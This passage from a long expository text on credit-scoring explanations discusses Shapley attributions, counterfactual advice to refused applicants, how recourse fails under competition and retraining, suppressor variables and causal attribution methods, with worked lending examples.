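The method misses effects that cancel out, as shown earlier, and it can also divide the credit score's attribution incorrectly when the bank's model is not linear. Suppose the bank adds 0.60 to the log odds of anyone with a credit score of 620 or lower. The reference applicant has a score of 680. Another applicant has a score of 600 because she lost 60 points for late payments and 20 for inquiries. The method attributes 0.45 to late payments and 0.15 to inquiries. But the late payments alone would have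 brought her down to 620, while the inquiries alone would have left her at 660. The Shapley values for the two models combined are therefore 0.60 for late payments and 0 for inquiries, so the method lists inquiries as a reason when they had no effect on the result.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be better for high-stakes decisions, but add that neither is feasible when credit scores come from proprietary models. Their method works only if every company in the series cooperates, and a credit bureau might worry about revealing its formula. If the formula is linear and the bank has the applicant's file, the bank can recover the bureau's weights by dividing each φⱼ by the applicant's difference from the reference on that feature. The division of labour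 also matters in law. In a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

### Choices that affect every applicant

An attribution shows how a score divides among an applicant's features, but not what the score predicts. One lender may define default as paying 30 days late, and another as 90. Someone who often pays a month late but always pays in full could be a high risk under the first definition and a low risk under the second. The veterans' organization also had a choice of target. It could multiply two predictions, predict the amount of each donation, or predict whether the donation would exceed the break-even point. These targets could rank households differently, but an attribution for one household would not show the alternatives.

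A lender's model may be trained to predict what its staff would have decided rather than whether borrowers will repay. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier decisions on refinancing applications, which the office calls arbitrary. If a lender's staff had distrusted graduates of a certain college, the college would get a positive attribution in such a model, just as it would if its graduates really defaulted more often.

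The choice of training data can be just as hard to see. Lenders observe repayment only for people who received loans. Suppose a lender's staff used to accept people with missed payments only if they had very secure jobs. Few of these borrowers defaulted, so a model trained on their records, without job security as a feature, would give missed payments too little weight. A new applicant with a missed payment and an insecure job would get a small attribution for the missed payment, which would describe the model correctly but understate the risk.

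Other effects show up only when someone compares many applicants. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The Attorney General's Office alleges that this variable was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. An attribution could have shown one applicant how much her college counted against her, but not any such difference between groups.

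The threshold is also the lender's choice. If a repaid loan earns G and a default costs L, lending makes a profit on average when (1 − p)G > pL, or

$$p<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

A lender that earns $1,900 on a good loan and loses $8,100 on a bad one breaks even at a risk of 19 percent. If its own borrowing costs rise by $400 a loan, its gain on a good loan falls to $1,500 and the break-even risk falls to 15.6 percent. An applicant with a risk of 17 percent would have got a loan before the change but not after it. Her score and attributions are the same in both cases. The decision changed because of the lender's borrowing costs, which are not a feature of any applicant. Under a quota, such as one that selects the top 5 percent of households, the threshold depends on everyone else's scores too.

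### Wrong data

Model scores and attributions are both calculated from the inputs, whether or not the inputs are true. Suppose the missed payment on the record of the woman refused by the invented lender belongs to a stranger with the same name. Without it she would score −1.9, a risk of 13 percent, and the lender would accept her. The attribution for the missed payment is +0.40 whether the entry is hers or not. She can use the attribution to see which entry to check, and an error there might be a ground for reversing the refusal, but she has to discover the error herself.

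Even very large data errors can be hard to see in attributions. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from US health survey data collected between 1999 and 2008, and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. For the last four years, they deliberately recorded weights in pounds instead of kilograms, so a person weighing 80 kilograms appeared as 176. The attributions for weight became skewed but kept the same general shape, and they say the error might have been difficult to spot if they had not coloured the points by survey period.

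Attributing the model's error instead of its prediction worked better, but only for people who had died. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made it overestimate these people's chances of survival, and weight accounted for much of the error. For people who survived, the same inflated weights made the predictions look more accurate. The check also requires knowing the outcome, which a lender doesn't always know. Someone who never receives a loan can't repay it or default, so the lender can't compute the model's error for her.

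Special codes can cause similar confusion. In the home equity test, a low value for months since the last delinquency counted in an applicant's favour, which seems backwards. The reason may be that the data set uses negative numbers for people with no delinquency on record. A reader who took the feature's name literally would conclude from the attribution that a person who had always paid on time had recently fallen behind.

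Perhaps few lenders are well prepared to prevent such mistakes. Singh and colleagues report that only a few of the 13 banks said they were effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models.

### Explaining the whole pipeline at once

One could avoid many of these problems by treating the whole pipeline as a function that takes an application and returns a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that SHAP can explain the pipeline's decisions even when there are more than two possible ones. SHAP is then applied to a second function, which returns 1 if an altered application gets the same decision as the original and 0 otherwise.

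This works for the applicant with one year of credit history. When she is compared with the average applicant, her short history is enough for a refusal whatever the values of utilization and missed payments, and without it neither of those leads to a refusal. History therefore gets the whole attribution, and the other two get zero.

The result is less satisfactory for someone who would fail at two stages. Suppose an applicant has one year of history, three missed payments and average utilization. Her history fails the eligibility rule, and her missed payments would put her over the risk model's threshold even with an average history. Either is enough for a refusal, so each gets half of the attribution. But if the lender applies the rule first, it refused her before the risk model ran. The CFPB commentary would require the lender to disclose the history rule, but the attribution gives equal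 weight to the missed payments, which played no part in the refusal. This happens because treating the pipeline as a function preserves which decision each application receives but not the order in which the stages run.

Computing the attribution also requires access to every stage, so every company involved must be willing to score altered applications, though none has to reveal its code. With 22 features and one reference applicant, an exact calculation could take 2²², or about 4.2 million, runs. Sampling reduces the number but makes the results less stable. The lender must also have kept the data it used on the day and the versions of the models, rules and thresholds then in force. The ECB found that no bank in its workshops let its models continue learning after deployment, which should make it easier to reproduce an old score.

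Human review is harder to reproduce. A lender could ask underwriters to assess altered applications, but two underwriters might disagree, and one might judge the same application differently on another day. The lender could instead train a model to imitate the underwriters, but the attribution would then explain that model rather than the underwriters' decisions.

The Earnest settlement shows what records a lender can keep. For each application, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office requires the company to store the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision and any price offered. Earnest must also keep a list of its knockout rules, with their features, thresholds and dates in force, and document underwriters' decisions for at least four years. With such records, an examiner could often find the stage at which an application failed without computing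 Shapley values. If that stage was the risk model, an attribution of the score would be relevant to the refusal.

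## Moving thresholds and other assumptions behind advice to applicants

A lender with good records can establish why it refused an applicant last month. An applicant who reads "your utilization was too high" will probably also take it as advice for her next application. She is then using an explanation of a past decision to predict a future one, and the prediction can fail even if the explanation was correct.

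The woman refused by the invented lender could reach its threshold of −1.45 by lowering her utilization from 60 to 55 percent. With $6,000 owed on a $10,000 credit limit, that means paying off $500. For this to get her a loan, she has to find the $500, nothing else in her file can get worse, and the lender has to use the same model and threshold when she returns.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine conditions of this kind. They treat counterfactual explanations and principal reasons together because both name a few features and leave out the rest. In their view, the usefulness of such explanations depends on four assumptions:

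1. A change in a feature's value clearly corresponds to an action in the real world.
2. The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
3. The explanation can ignore decisions in other areas of the person's life.
4. The model is stable over time, monotonic and limited to binary outcomes.

### From a feature to something an applicant can do

The woman could lower her utilization in several ways. Suppose she keeps her $500 and opens a second card with a $1,000 limit. Her utilization falls to 6,000/11,000, or 54.5 percent, which should be enough. But if the lender measures credit history by the average age of her accounts, and the old card was her only one, her history drops from five years to two and a half. That adds 0.05 to her score and cancels nearly all of the gain, so the lender refuses her again. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example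 with income and length of employment. Someone who takes a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero and may still fall short, while someone who waits for a raise improves on both features and so needs a smaller increase in pay.

Many methods compare changes in different features by how widely each feature varies in the training data. The woman's alternatives were 5 points less utilization or 2.5 more years of history. If a lender's customers typically differ by 25 points and 5 years, these changes are 0.2 and 0.5 of the typical difference, so the method recommends paying down the card. If their histories typically differ by 20 years instead, the second change is only 0.125 of the typical difference, and the method recommends waiting 2.5 years instead of paying off $500. Neither calculation includes how difficult either change would be for her.

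Advice that helps an applicant get a loan can harm her in other ways. Barocas and colleagues mention an applicant who wants a new job for its better health insurance and should not turn it down merely because a refusal notice mentioned length of employment. Other commitments can also undo the benefit of following the advice. If paying $500 to the card company leaves the woman short and she misses a car payment, her score rises by 0.5, ten times as much as the $500 payment lowered it. A lender that knew about her savings, health and family could give better advice, but collecting that information would invade her privacy.

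Monotonicity matters because people rarely land exactly on a recommended value. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their current job but not those with five or more. Someone who follows the advice to stay longer could overshoot that range before reapplying, which cannot happen with a monotonic model.

Lenders also set prices, so the outcome is harder to treat as binary. Suppose the invented lender gives its lowest rate only to people who score −1.9 or less. Paying off $500 would get the woman a loan, but to get the lowest rate she would have to pay off $5,000, bringing her utilization to 10 percent. The lender chooses which outcome its advice targets, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it could choose the most profitable one.

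### How advice goes out of date

Applicants have the least control over stability. Suppose the woman pays her $500 and reapplies six months later.

The lender may have a new budget or be less willing to take risks. If its borrowing costs rise by $400 a loan, as in the earlier break-even example, its threshold falls from 19 to 15.6 percent, or −1.69 in log odds. The applicant would then need to repay $2,900 to lower her utilization to about 31 percent. Similarly, the Lending Club applicant needed two changes instead of one after a small cut in the threshold.

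The lender may instead have retrained its model. Suppose a missed payment now adds 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the weight on utilization has dropped from 1.0 to 0.5. Her original record would still score −1.4, but her improved one would score −1.425, which is over the limit. She would have needed a utilization of 50 percent to meet it.

A change in the pool of applicants matters a great deal at a lender that can make only a limited number of loans, but makes no immediate difference at one that accepts everyone below a fixed risk.

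### Two hundred loans for a thousand applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in spring and funds the 200 people with the lowest default risk. The riskiest of them has a risk of 8 percent, so the lender tells the refused applicants how to get down to 8 percent. In autumn it has money for another 200 loans. By then, 300 of the refused applicants have followed the advice, and their risks are spread evenly between 7 and 8 percent. Another 700 people apply for the first time. They have the same mix of risks as the spring applicants, so a fifth of them meet the old cut-off.

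| Autumn applicants | Risk below 7% | 7 to 8% | Above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80 | 60 | 560 |
| Returning after following the advice | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The 80 new applicants below 7 percent get loans first. That leaves 120 loans for the 360 people between 7 and 8 percent, so the cut-off falls to about 7.3 percent. Of the 300 people who followed the advice, 100 get a loan and the lender refuses the other 200 again. The model and the budget have not changed since spring. If only 60 people had followed the advice, exactly 200 applicants would have met the old cut-off and all would have got loans.

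Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds, starting with 100 applicants, with 10 places and 8 to 12 newcomers in each round. They defined "recourse reliability" as the share of people accepted among those who had acted on advice and reached the previous cut-off. In the loan example it is 100/300, or one third. In one version of the simulation, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. When each had at least about an even chance of following it and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, reliability was close to zero. Everyone who followed the advice landed on the same score, so the cut-off barely moved in these runs, which shows that a stable cut-off is not enough to make advice reliable.

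*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) made earlier simulations more realistic by letting applicants give up, fail to make a change or wait several rounds before reapplying. Advice that aimed at the most recent cut-off was reliable only about 40 percent of the time. A program trained to choose higher targets that would stay valid for up to five rounds could raise reliability to about 95 percent. However, fewer applicants managed to carry out the harder changes, and the number who succeeded fell further the longer the advice had to last.

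In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) used real records, including two credit data sets, and usually accepted the top 40 percent of applicants. Jabbari then simulated changes by the refused applicants and ranked everyone again. Aiming for the original cut-off took effort but led to hardly more acceptances than doing nothing. Higher targets worked better. On a set of census records, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 (where 1 is a change of one standard deviation in one feature) increased the share of refused people who later succeeded from 9.6 to 51.4 percent. The average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11.

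Jabbari's experiment had a fixed number of places, so each of these successes displaced someone else. The people accepted at first had to compete again but could not improve their records, which made them easier to displace than real rivals might be. All three studies also simulated how people respond to advice. Lenders have records of real people reapplying, but De Toni, Teso and colleagues note in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) that these are usually proprietary. The simulations also don't show how many consumer lenders limit the number of loans they make.

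The problem remains when there are several lenders. Suppose 100 refused applicants would all find it easiest to qualify at the same bank, which has 20 loans left. Advising any one of them to apply there is sound, but if all 100 follow that advice, 80 will not get a loan. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, calculate which applicants should go to which lenders to maximize total benefit. They assume that a central planner makes the assignments, but competing banks have no such planner.

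### When followed advice changes the next model

Advice can also stop working as more people follow it, even if the lender has a fixed threshold and unlimited money. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a default risk of up to 12 percent. Its 1,000 low-utilization borrowers default at a rate of 10 percent, while people with high utilization default at a rate of 25 percent. On the lender's advice, 500 people with high utilization lower it by moving their card debt to a creditor that does not report to the credit bureau. The lender accepts them, and they still default at a rate of 25 percent. The low-utilization group now has 100 + 125 = 225 defaults among 1,500 people, or 15 percent. If the lender retrains a model that uses only utilization, it will refuse the next person who follows the same advice, along with people whose utilization was always low.

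*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in several simulated settings and in a model of college admissions based on real grades. The researchers retrained each model on data that included people who had followed its advice. In the admissions test, the acceptance rate for these people then fell by nearly 80 percent under two standard methods of giving advice. It did not change under a third method, which recommends only changes to causes of the outcome. The 80 percent figure is not typical, because each setting had one cause and one symptom, and the researchers made the symptom easier to change so that the standard methods would choose it. But it does show that how long advice stays valid can depend on whether following it improves the actual outcome being predicted.

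A step that makes applicants more likely to be qualified may still not get them accepted. In one of König and colleagues' constructed examples, an employer accepts applicants with a degree because 55 percent of them are qualified. It tells rejected applicants to get a degree, but getting one makes only 18 percent of them qualified. They do worse than other graduates because the advice went only to people already known to be weak candidates. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all graduates falls to about 43 percent, and the updated model rejects every graduate.

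An applicant's own circumstances can also change while she follows the advice. De Toni and colleagues kept the model fixed and added trends to the data, such as fluctuating incomes. On a loan data set, the best ordinary method succeeded for 92 percent of people at time step 50, 65 percent at step 60 and 39 percent at step 100. A method that forecast the trends succeeded for 72 percent at step 100, though its results varied widely between runs. On another data set, one ordinary method still worked for 97 percent of people at step 100, so how quickly advice stops working depends heavily on the trend and the features.

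### Promises and safety margins

Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat counterfactual explanations as promises. If an applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to accept her even if it had changed its model in the meantime. This moves the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender. In the break-even example, a lender whose costs have risen earns $1,500 on a good loan and loses $8,100 on a bad one. Honouring its promise to the woman, whose risk of default is now 19 percent, would cost it 0.19 × 8,100 − 0.81 × 1,500 = $324 on average.

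A bank might accept that cost for a few months but not indefinitely, so an expiry date is a reasonable compromise. A lender with a fixed number of loans would also have to limit how many promises it makes. The lender with 200 loans, for example, could not keep 300 promises even if it turned away every new applicant.

Limiting advice to people who are likely to benefit can prevent wasted effort. In one of Jabbari's simulations, giving advice to everyone who could reach the original cut-off, instead of to a selected group, raised average effort by half but raised the success rate only from 13.9 to 14.4 percent. But the selection can be unequal. On another data set, 84 percent of eligible men received advice, compared with 67 percent of eligible women.

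Conditional offers can also harm applicants. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) shows in a theoretical model that a lender that can make such offers may impose a burdensome requirement on applicants it would otherwise have accepted outright.

A lender can also recommend a larger change than the applicant needs today, as a safety margin. If the lender had told the woman to repay $2,900 instead of $500, she would have been protected when the threshold fell to 15.6 percent. If the threshold had stayed the same, she would have repaid $2,400 more than necessary.

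Margins are less useful when everyone gets the same one. Suppose the lender with 200 loans had told people to aim for just under 7 percent, and the same 300 had done so. The 80 new applicants with still lower risks would come first, leaving 120 loans for the 300. All 300 would have worked harder than before, but only 20 more of them would have got a loan.

Researchers have developed many ways to set the margin. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) looks for changes to the input that lead to a confident prediction with little uncertainty, and gives probabilistic guarantees that the prediction will survive a model update. Such guarantees cover only certain kinds of model change. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested methods against eight kinds on four data sets and found that the methods ranked differently depending on the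 kind. Guarantees against small changes in a model's parameters did little to predict what would happen after retraining. De Toni and colleagues prove that any fixed margin will eventually be too small under some trend.

Some of the published results are also hard to reproduce. When *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the experiments for ROAR, an early method of this kind, 36 of 72 measurements came within 15 percent of the originals. The success rates generally matched well, but the cost of the changes often did not.

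A margin puts the whole burden of an unstable model on the applicant. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) looks for a way to share that burden using model multiplicity, which means that many models can be about equally accurate. For instance, a lender choosing between two equally good new models could prefer the one that accepts more of the people who followed its earlier advice. Fonseca and colleagues suggest something simpler, measuring how often advice has worked and telling applicants. It would have been useful to tell the 300, for example, "Of the people who did this last year, a third got a loan."

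### Explaining the refusal before giving advice

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that lenders should put understanding before recourse. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of his age. The bank could tell him that he would have got the loan if he were five to ten years younger, or if he had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 a year more. Only the second gives him something he can act on, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that explanations that pick the features easiest to change may conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race.

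Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that advice shifts responsibility to the applicant. They compare this to a landlord who built with illegally flammable materials telling tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned less furniture. A single refusal may also have thousands of counterfactual explanations, so a company can search for one that suits it, which they call "explanation hacking". A lender that tries several reference groups and reports the most convenient Shapley values has much the same freedom, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest that the danger is unique to counterfactual methods.

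Sullivan and Kasirzadeh develop their alternative less than their criticism. They want explanations to identify the "core" reasons for a decision, but leave the method to later research. Their example of the 65-year-old is easy because they stipulate that age has the most weight and that the age explanation is closest to the decision boundary. In the earlier examples with interacting features, the feature with the most weight sometimes had no effect on the decision. An applicant who needs money may also have little use for a reason he can't change, although they reply that knowing which options are closed helps people plan.

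Still, unlike advice, an accurate account of a past refusal remains true when the threshold moves. A lender can give both if it keeps them separate. It could tell the woman that, compared with the average applicant, her missed payment raised her score the most, although she can't undo it. It could then add that a utilization of 55 percent would have got her the loan, and say how long it will honour that figure.

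## What attributions say about why people default

The lender can truthfully tell the refused woman that her missed payment raised her score the most. But she missed the payment because she lost her job, so the missed payment isn't necessarily why she would default.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings of "this feature matters" by asking what would have to be true for it not to matter. Three of them concern the world rather than the model:

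| Claim about a feature | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| It is associated with default | People default at the same rate whatever its value |
| It adds information | Among people with the same values for all other features, the default rate is the same whatever its value |
| It causes default | Changing it would leave the default rate as it was |

Whether a feature helps predict default is a separate question from whether changing it would prevent default. Suppose job loss leads to default only by making people miss payments. Once a lender has the full payment record, knowing about the job loss adds nothing to the prediction, yet preventing job losses would still prevent defaults. Recent credit inquiries may be the reverse case. People in financial trouble apply for more credit, so inquiries can help predict default, but deleting them from a file would not help anyone repay.

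A feature can also help predict default without being associated with it on its own. Suppose two yes/no features are independent, each is "yes" for half the population, and people default when exactly one of them is "yes". Among people with the same value of one feature, half default, but someone who knows both features can predict every default.

### Useful to the model but unrelated to default

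Suppose a person's risk depends on z, the card debt she carries over from month to month. The lender can't see z. It sees her statement balance x₁, which is the carried debt plus d, this month's purchases, and it sees the purchases separately as x₂. Purchases are independent of carried debt. Then

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f=x_1-x_2=z$$

The best model subtracts purchases from the balance and recovers the carried debt exactly. Two applicants each carry $2,000, and the averages are $1,500 of carried debt and $1,000 of purchases. Their interventional attributions, in dollars of carried debt, are:

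| | Purchases | Balance | Attribution of balance | Attribution of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | $3,000 | $5,000 | +2,500 | −2,000 |
| Second applicant | $0 | $2,000 | −500 | +1,000 |

Both applicants correctly score $500 above average. But a notice based on the second row would tell the applicant that she spent too little, although people who spend little are no more likely to default. Conditional attributions don't solve the problem, because if carried debt and purchases are normally distributed with the same spread, they give purchases −375 for the first applicant and +375 for the second.

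Statisticians call a feature like purchases a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome but helps a model by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same three equations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to correct the reading, so age would get an attribution.

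The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two features have correlated noise, but only the first contains any signal. The best linear model gives the second feature −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If c is 0.8 and the first feature is twice as noisy as the second, the feature unrelated to the outcome gets a weight 1.6 times as large in magnitude as that of the informative one.

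Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to give a feature a non-zero number only if it is associated with the outcome, which they call the statistical association property. They list slopes, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that lack it. The weights of a linear model lack it too, so using a simple model doesn't avoid the problem. An early benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly when the data contained suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) pointed out that attributions alone can't show whether an image classifier relies on a watermark as a shortcut or subtracts it from the picture.

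The attribution is arguably right about the model. If a clerk enters a smaller number for purchases and leaves the balance unchanged, the score rises, and a lender that dropped the purchases column would predict default less accurately. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim only to find the features a model uses, but object that even "using a feature" is ambiguous, because the model's output is statistically independent of purchases. An applicant who really spent $500 less would also have a balance $500 lower, so her score would stay the same.

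The reply successfully defends the arithmetic. But it rests on the distinction Janzing and colleagues drew between an entry in a program and a fact about a person, so it can't support a conclusion about borrowers. The association property, however, is too strict for some claims about the world. Purchases add information once the lender knows the balance. In the example with two yes/no features, neither feature could receive any attribution under the property, even though together they determine who defaults.

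The same limit applies to a remedy called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. Purchases correctly get zero because they are uncorrelated with carried debt, but features that are informative only in combination would also get zero.

### How much a feature adds

Sudjianto and Burakov's conditional weight of evidence measures added information for one applicant. For a block of features j, such as her revolving credit record, it is the log odds of default given her whole record minus the log odds given everything except that block:

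$$W_j(x)=\ln\frac{P(Y{=}1\mid x)}{P(Y{=}0\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(Y{=}1\mid x_{-j})}{P(Y{=}0\mid x_{-j})}$$

Here Y = 1 means default and x₋ⱼ is the record without block j. Suppose 10 percent of the people who match her on everything except her revolving record default, and 20 percent of those who match her on that too. The odds of default are then 2.25 times as high, as in the earlier example, so her revolving record supplies 0.81 units of evidence.

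Traditional credit scorecards use a simpler weight of evidence, calculated for each category across the whole population. A utilization of 85 percent gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. The conditional version can differ between those two applicants. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, utilization below 20 percent had a traditional weight of −1.71. For these people, the conditional evidence of the revolving record averaged −0.49 in established files and −0.12 in young ones, because other features already carried much of the same information.

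Conditional evidence does not add up to a total. Suppose two credit bureaus report the same late-payment flag, 10 percent of all applicants default, and 20 percent of those with the flag do. Anyone who knows one bureau's flag also knows the other's, so

$$P(Y{=}1\mid A,B)=P(Y{=}1\mid A)=P(Y{=}1\mid B)=0.2$$

Once either flag is known, adding the other leaves the log odds unchanged. Each flag therefore has conditional evidence of zero, although together they supply 0.81. The sum can also be too large. If two features are informative only together, each one's conditional evidence equals the total, so the sum is twice what it should be.

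Averaging over orders fixes the sum. The flag that enters first adds 0.81 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.405. These averages are Shapley values for a value function that uses actual default rates instead of model scores. They equal the Shapley values of the lender's own model if three conditions hold:

- The model's probabilities are correct.
- Missing features take values typical of people who share the known ones.
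- The calculation averages probabilities first and converts the result to log odds afterwards.

Sudjianto and Burakov prove that these conditions are sufficient. An ordinary SHAP calculation on log odds does not meet the last one, and a comparison with particular accepted applicants does not meet the last two.

They could calculate the true evidence for their simulated credit files. The table shows how well each block separates defaulters from others, measured as the average evidence among defaulters minus the average among everyone else.

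| Block | On its own | With the rest known | Averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.51 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Revolving credit | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Credit seeking | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Installment debt | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Public record | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| File age | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Installment debt is strongly associated with default but adds almost nothing once the lender knows the rest of the file, because the same financial stress also shows up in late payments, card use and inquiries. File age, by contrast, is more informative alongside the other features than alone, because its effect changes direction with utilization and nearly cancels out across the population.

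In one test, the researchers removed installment debt from the default formula, so it had no direct effect on risk. Its conditional evidence fell to exactly zero, but its order-averaged evidence for refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because most of it had come from installment debt's association with other blocks. Even a perfect model with the matching value function would therefore give a sizable Shapley value to a feature that adds nothing.

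Conditional evidence also helps interpret the extreme case from the same simulation, in which revolving credit contributed −0.07 or +1.14 depending on the comparison group. The applicant's revolving record had conditional evidence of +1.05 and the delinquency record +2.01, so both were bad signs about this applicant whichever group the lender used.

Lenders have to estimate these quantities from real files. In the simulation, the more accurate method trained one model on the full record and a second to predict the first model's probabilities from the record without the block. Its typical error was between 0.09 and 0.18, which is small for delinquency but about as large as the whole variation in installment evidence. The full model fitted well, and the researchers did not test the method with a full model that fitted poorly. Even an exact value would not be a causal effect, because learning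 that someone has a large balance is different from giving her one.

### Learning only from past borrowers

Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they made. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy accepted 69 percent of applicants, of whom 3.3 percent defaulted, compared with 8.7 percent of all applicants. The 31 percent it turned away would therefore have defaulted at a rate of about 21 percent, but a real lender would have no record of this.

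This can distort evidence even when the lender's estimates for complete records are right. Suppose half of the people who match an applicant on everything else have low utilization and default at a rate of 5 percent, and the other half have high utilization and default at a rate of 20 percent. The overall default rate is 12.5 percent, so high utilization provides 0.56 units of evidence. Now suppose the old policy accepted everyone with low utilization but only a quarter of those with high utilization. One in five accepted borrowers then has high utilization, and the overall default rate among accepted borrowers is 8 percent. The evidence from high utilization rises to 1.06 units, although the true relation between utilization and default is the same.

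The simulated policy had the same kind of effect. Among applicants the new model refused, using only past borrowers raised the evidence by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency. It made no difference for file age or installment debt, which the old policy had ignored. Under the old policy, 93 percent of the refused applicants would have had less than an even chance of a loan. So most people who need reasons for a refusal are of a kind the lender has seldom seen repay or default.

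The simulated policy used only information in the credit file. Selection is harder to correct for when staff also relied on something outside the file, such as job security, because past borrowers with a given file then default at a different rate than all applicants with that file would.

### Adding causes to Shapley values

Causal Shapley values use a value function that follows the effects of one feature on another:

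$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues used this notation for the inputs of a program, where setting one input left the others unchanged. Here it means changing the person's circumstances and letting the consequences follow, so losing a wage also raises utilization. Asymmetric Shapley values instead keep the conditional average but use only the orders in which causes enter before their effects.

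Suppose a lender's file includes a measure of lost income, a, as well as utilization, u. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6, only because losing income raises utilization. The model is f = 0.5a + u, so an applicant with a = u = 1 scores 1.5.

If only her lost income is known, her expected utilization is 0.6 and her expected score is 1.1. If only her utilization is known, a conditional average infers from it that she has probably lost income and gives 1.3. A causal average gives 1.0, because raising someone's card balance does not take away her wage. The methods divide the 1.5 as follows:

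| | Lost income | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Conditional | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Causal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Asymmetric | 1.10 | 0.40 |

The ranking reverses between the second row and the third. If the correlation came instead from illness, which can both reduce income and increase card spending, the data and the model could be the same, but the causal values would be 0.50 and 1.00. Calculating causal values therefore requires knowing which features affect which, and whether anything outside the file affects several of them. Researchers usually record this knowledge in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Asymmetric values require only the order of causes and effects.

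In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both methods. They argue that a cause that always enters first gets no credit for what it does in combination with its effects. In the earlier example, a late payment added 0.4 alone and 1.2 together with high utilization. If it always entered first, it would get 0.4 instead of 0.7. They also object that causal values consider the applicant's high utilization without the lost income that helped produce it. They propose attributing the score to the arrows of the graph instead of the features, which requires the same causal knowledge.

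Causal Shapley values still explain the model's score rather than default. At the invented lender, the woman's job loss would get no attribution because it isn't a feature. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) attributes the outcome itself. In its example, a doctor tests for diabetes with a glucose reading after the patient has eaten breakfast. The average reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 149 after 60 grams therefore makes diabetes almost certain. After 110 grams, the same reading leaves the probability at 15 percent, the rate in the whole population.

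Ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore tend to be negative for a large breakfast, as though it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's method measures how each feature is related to the outcome when the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. Setting the glucose reading breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. This correctly indicates that breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but it wrongly implies that breakfast adds no information, when a doctor who ignored it would misread the test.

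### Accepted but no safer

Advice that helps a refused applicant lower her score may also leave her risk of default unchanged. The woman owes $6,000 on a $10,000 limit and scores −1.4, but needs −1.45 or lower to be accepted. If her card company raises the limit to $12,000 and she borrows nothing more, her utilization falls to 50 percent and her score to −1.50, so the lender accepts her. Her debt, her income and her chance of finding work are the same as before.

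If her true risk was 19.8 percent, as the first score implied, it has not changed, but the model now puts it at 18.2 percent. With the earlier figures of $1,900 earned on a good loan and $8,100 lost on a bad one, the lender expects to gain about $76 on the loan but will lose about $78 on average. If she found a job instead, her risk might fall considerably, but the lender would still refuse her because employment is not in the model.

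*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to two uses of the word "counterfactual". Researchers who study causes choose a change and estimate how it would affect a real outcome. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from the desired prediction and relies on correlations in the training data, which may not reflect causes.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, proposed looking for the cheapest action that improves the actual outcome. For a loan, this means finding the least costly action a for which

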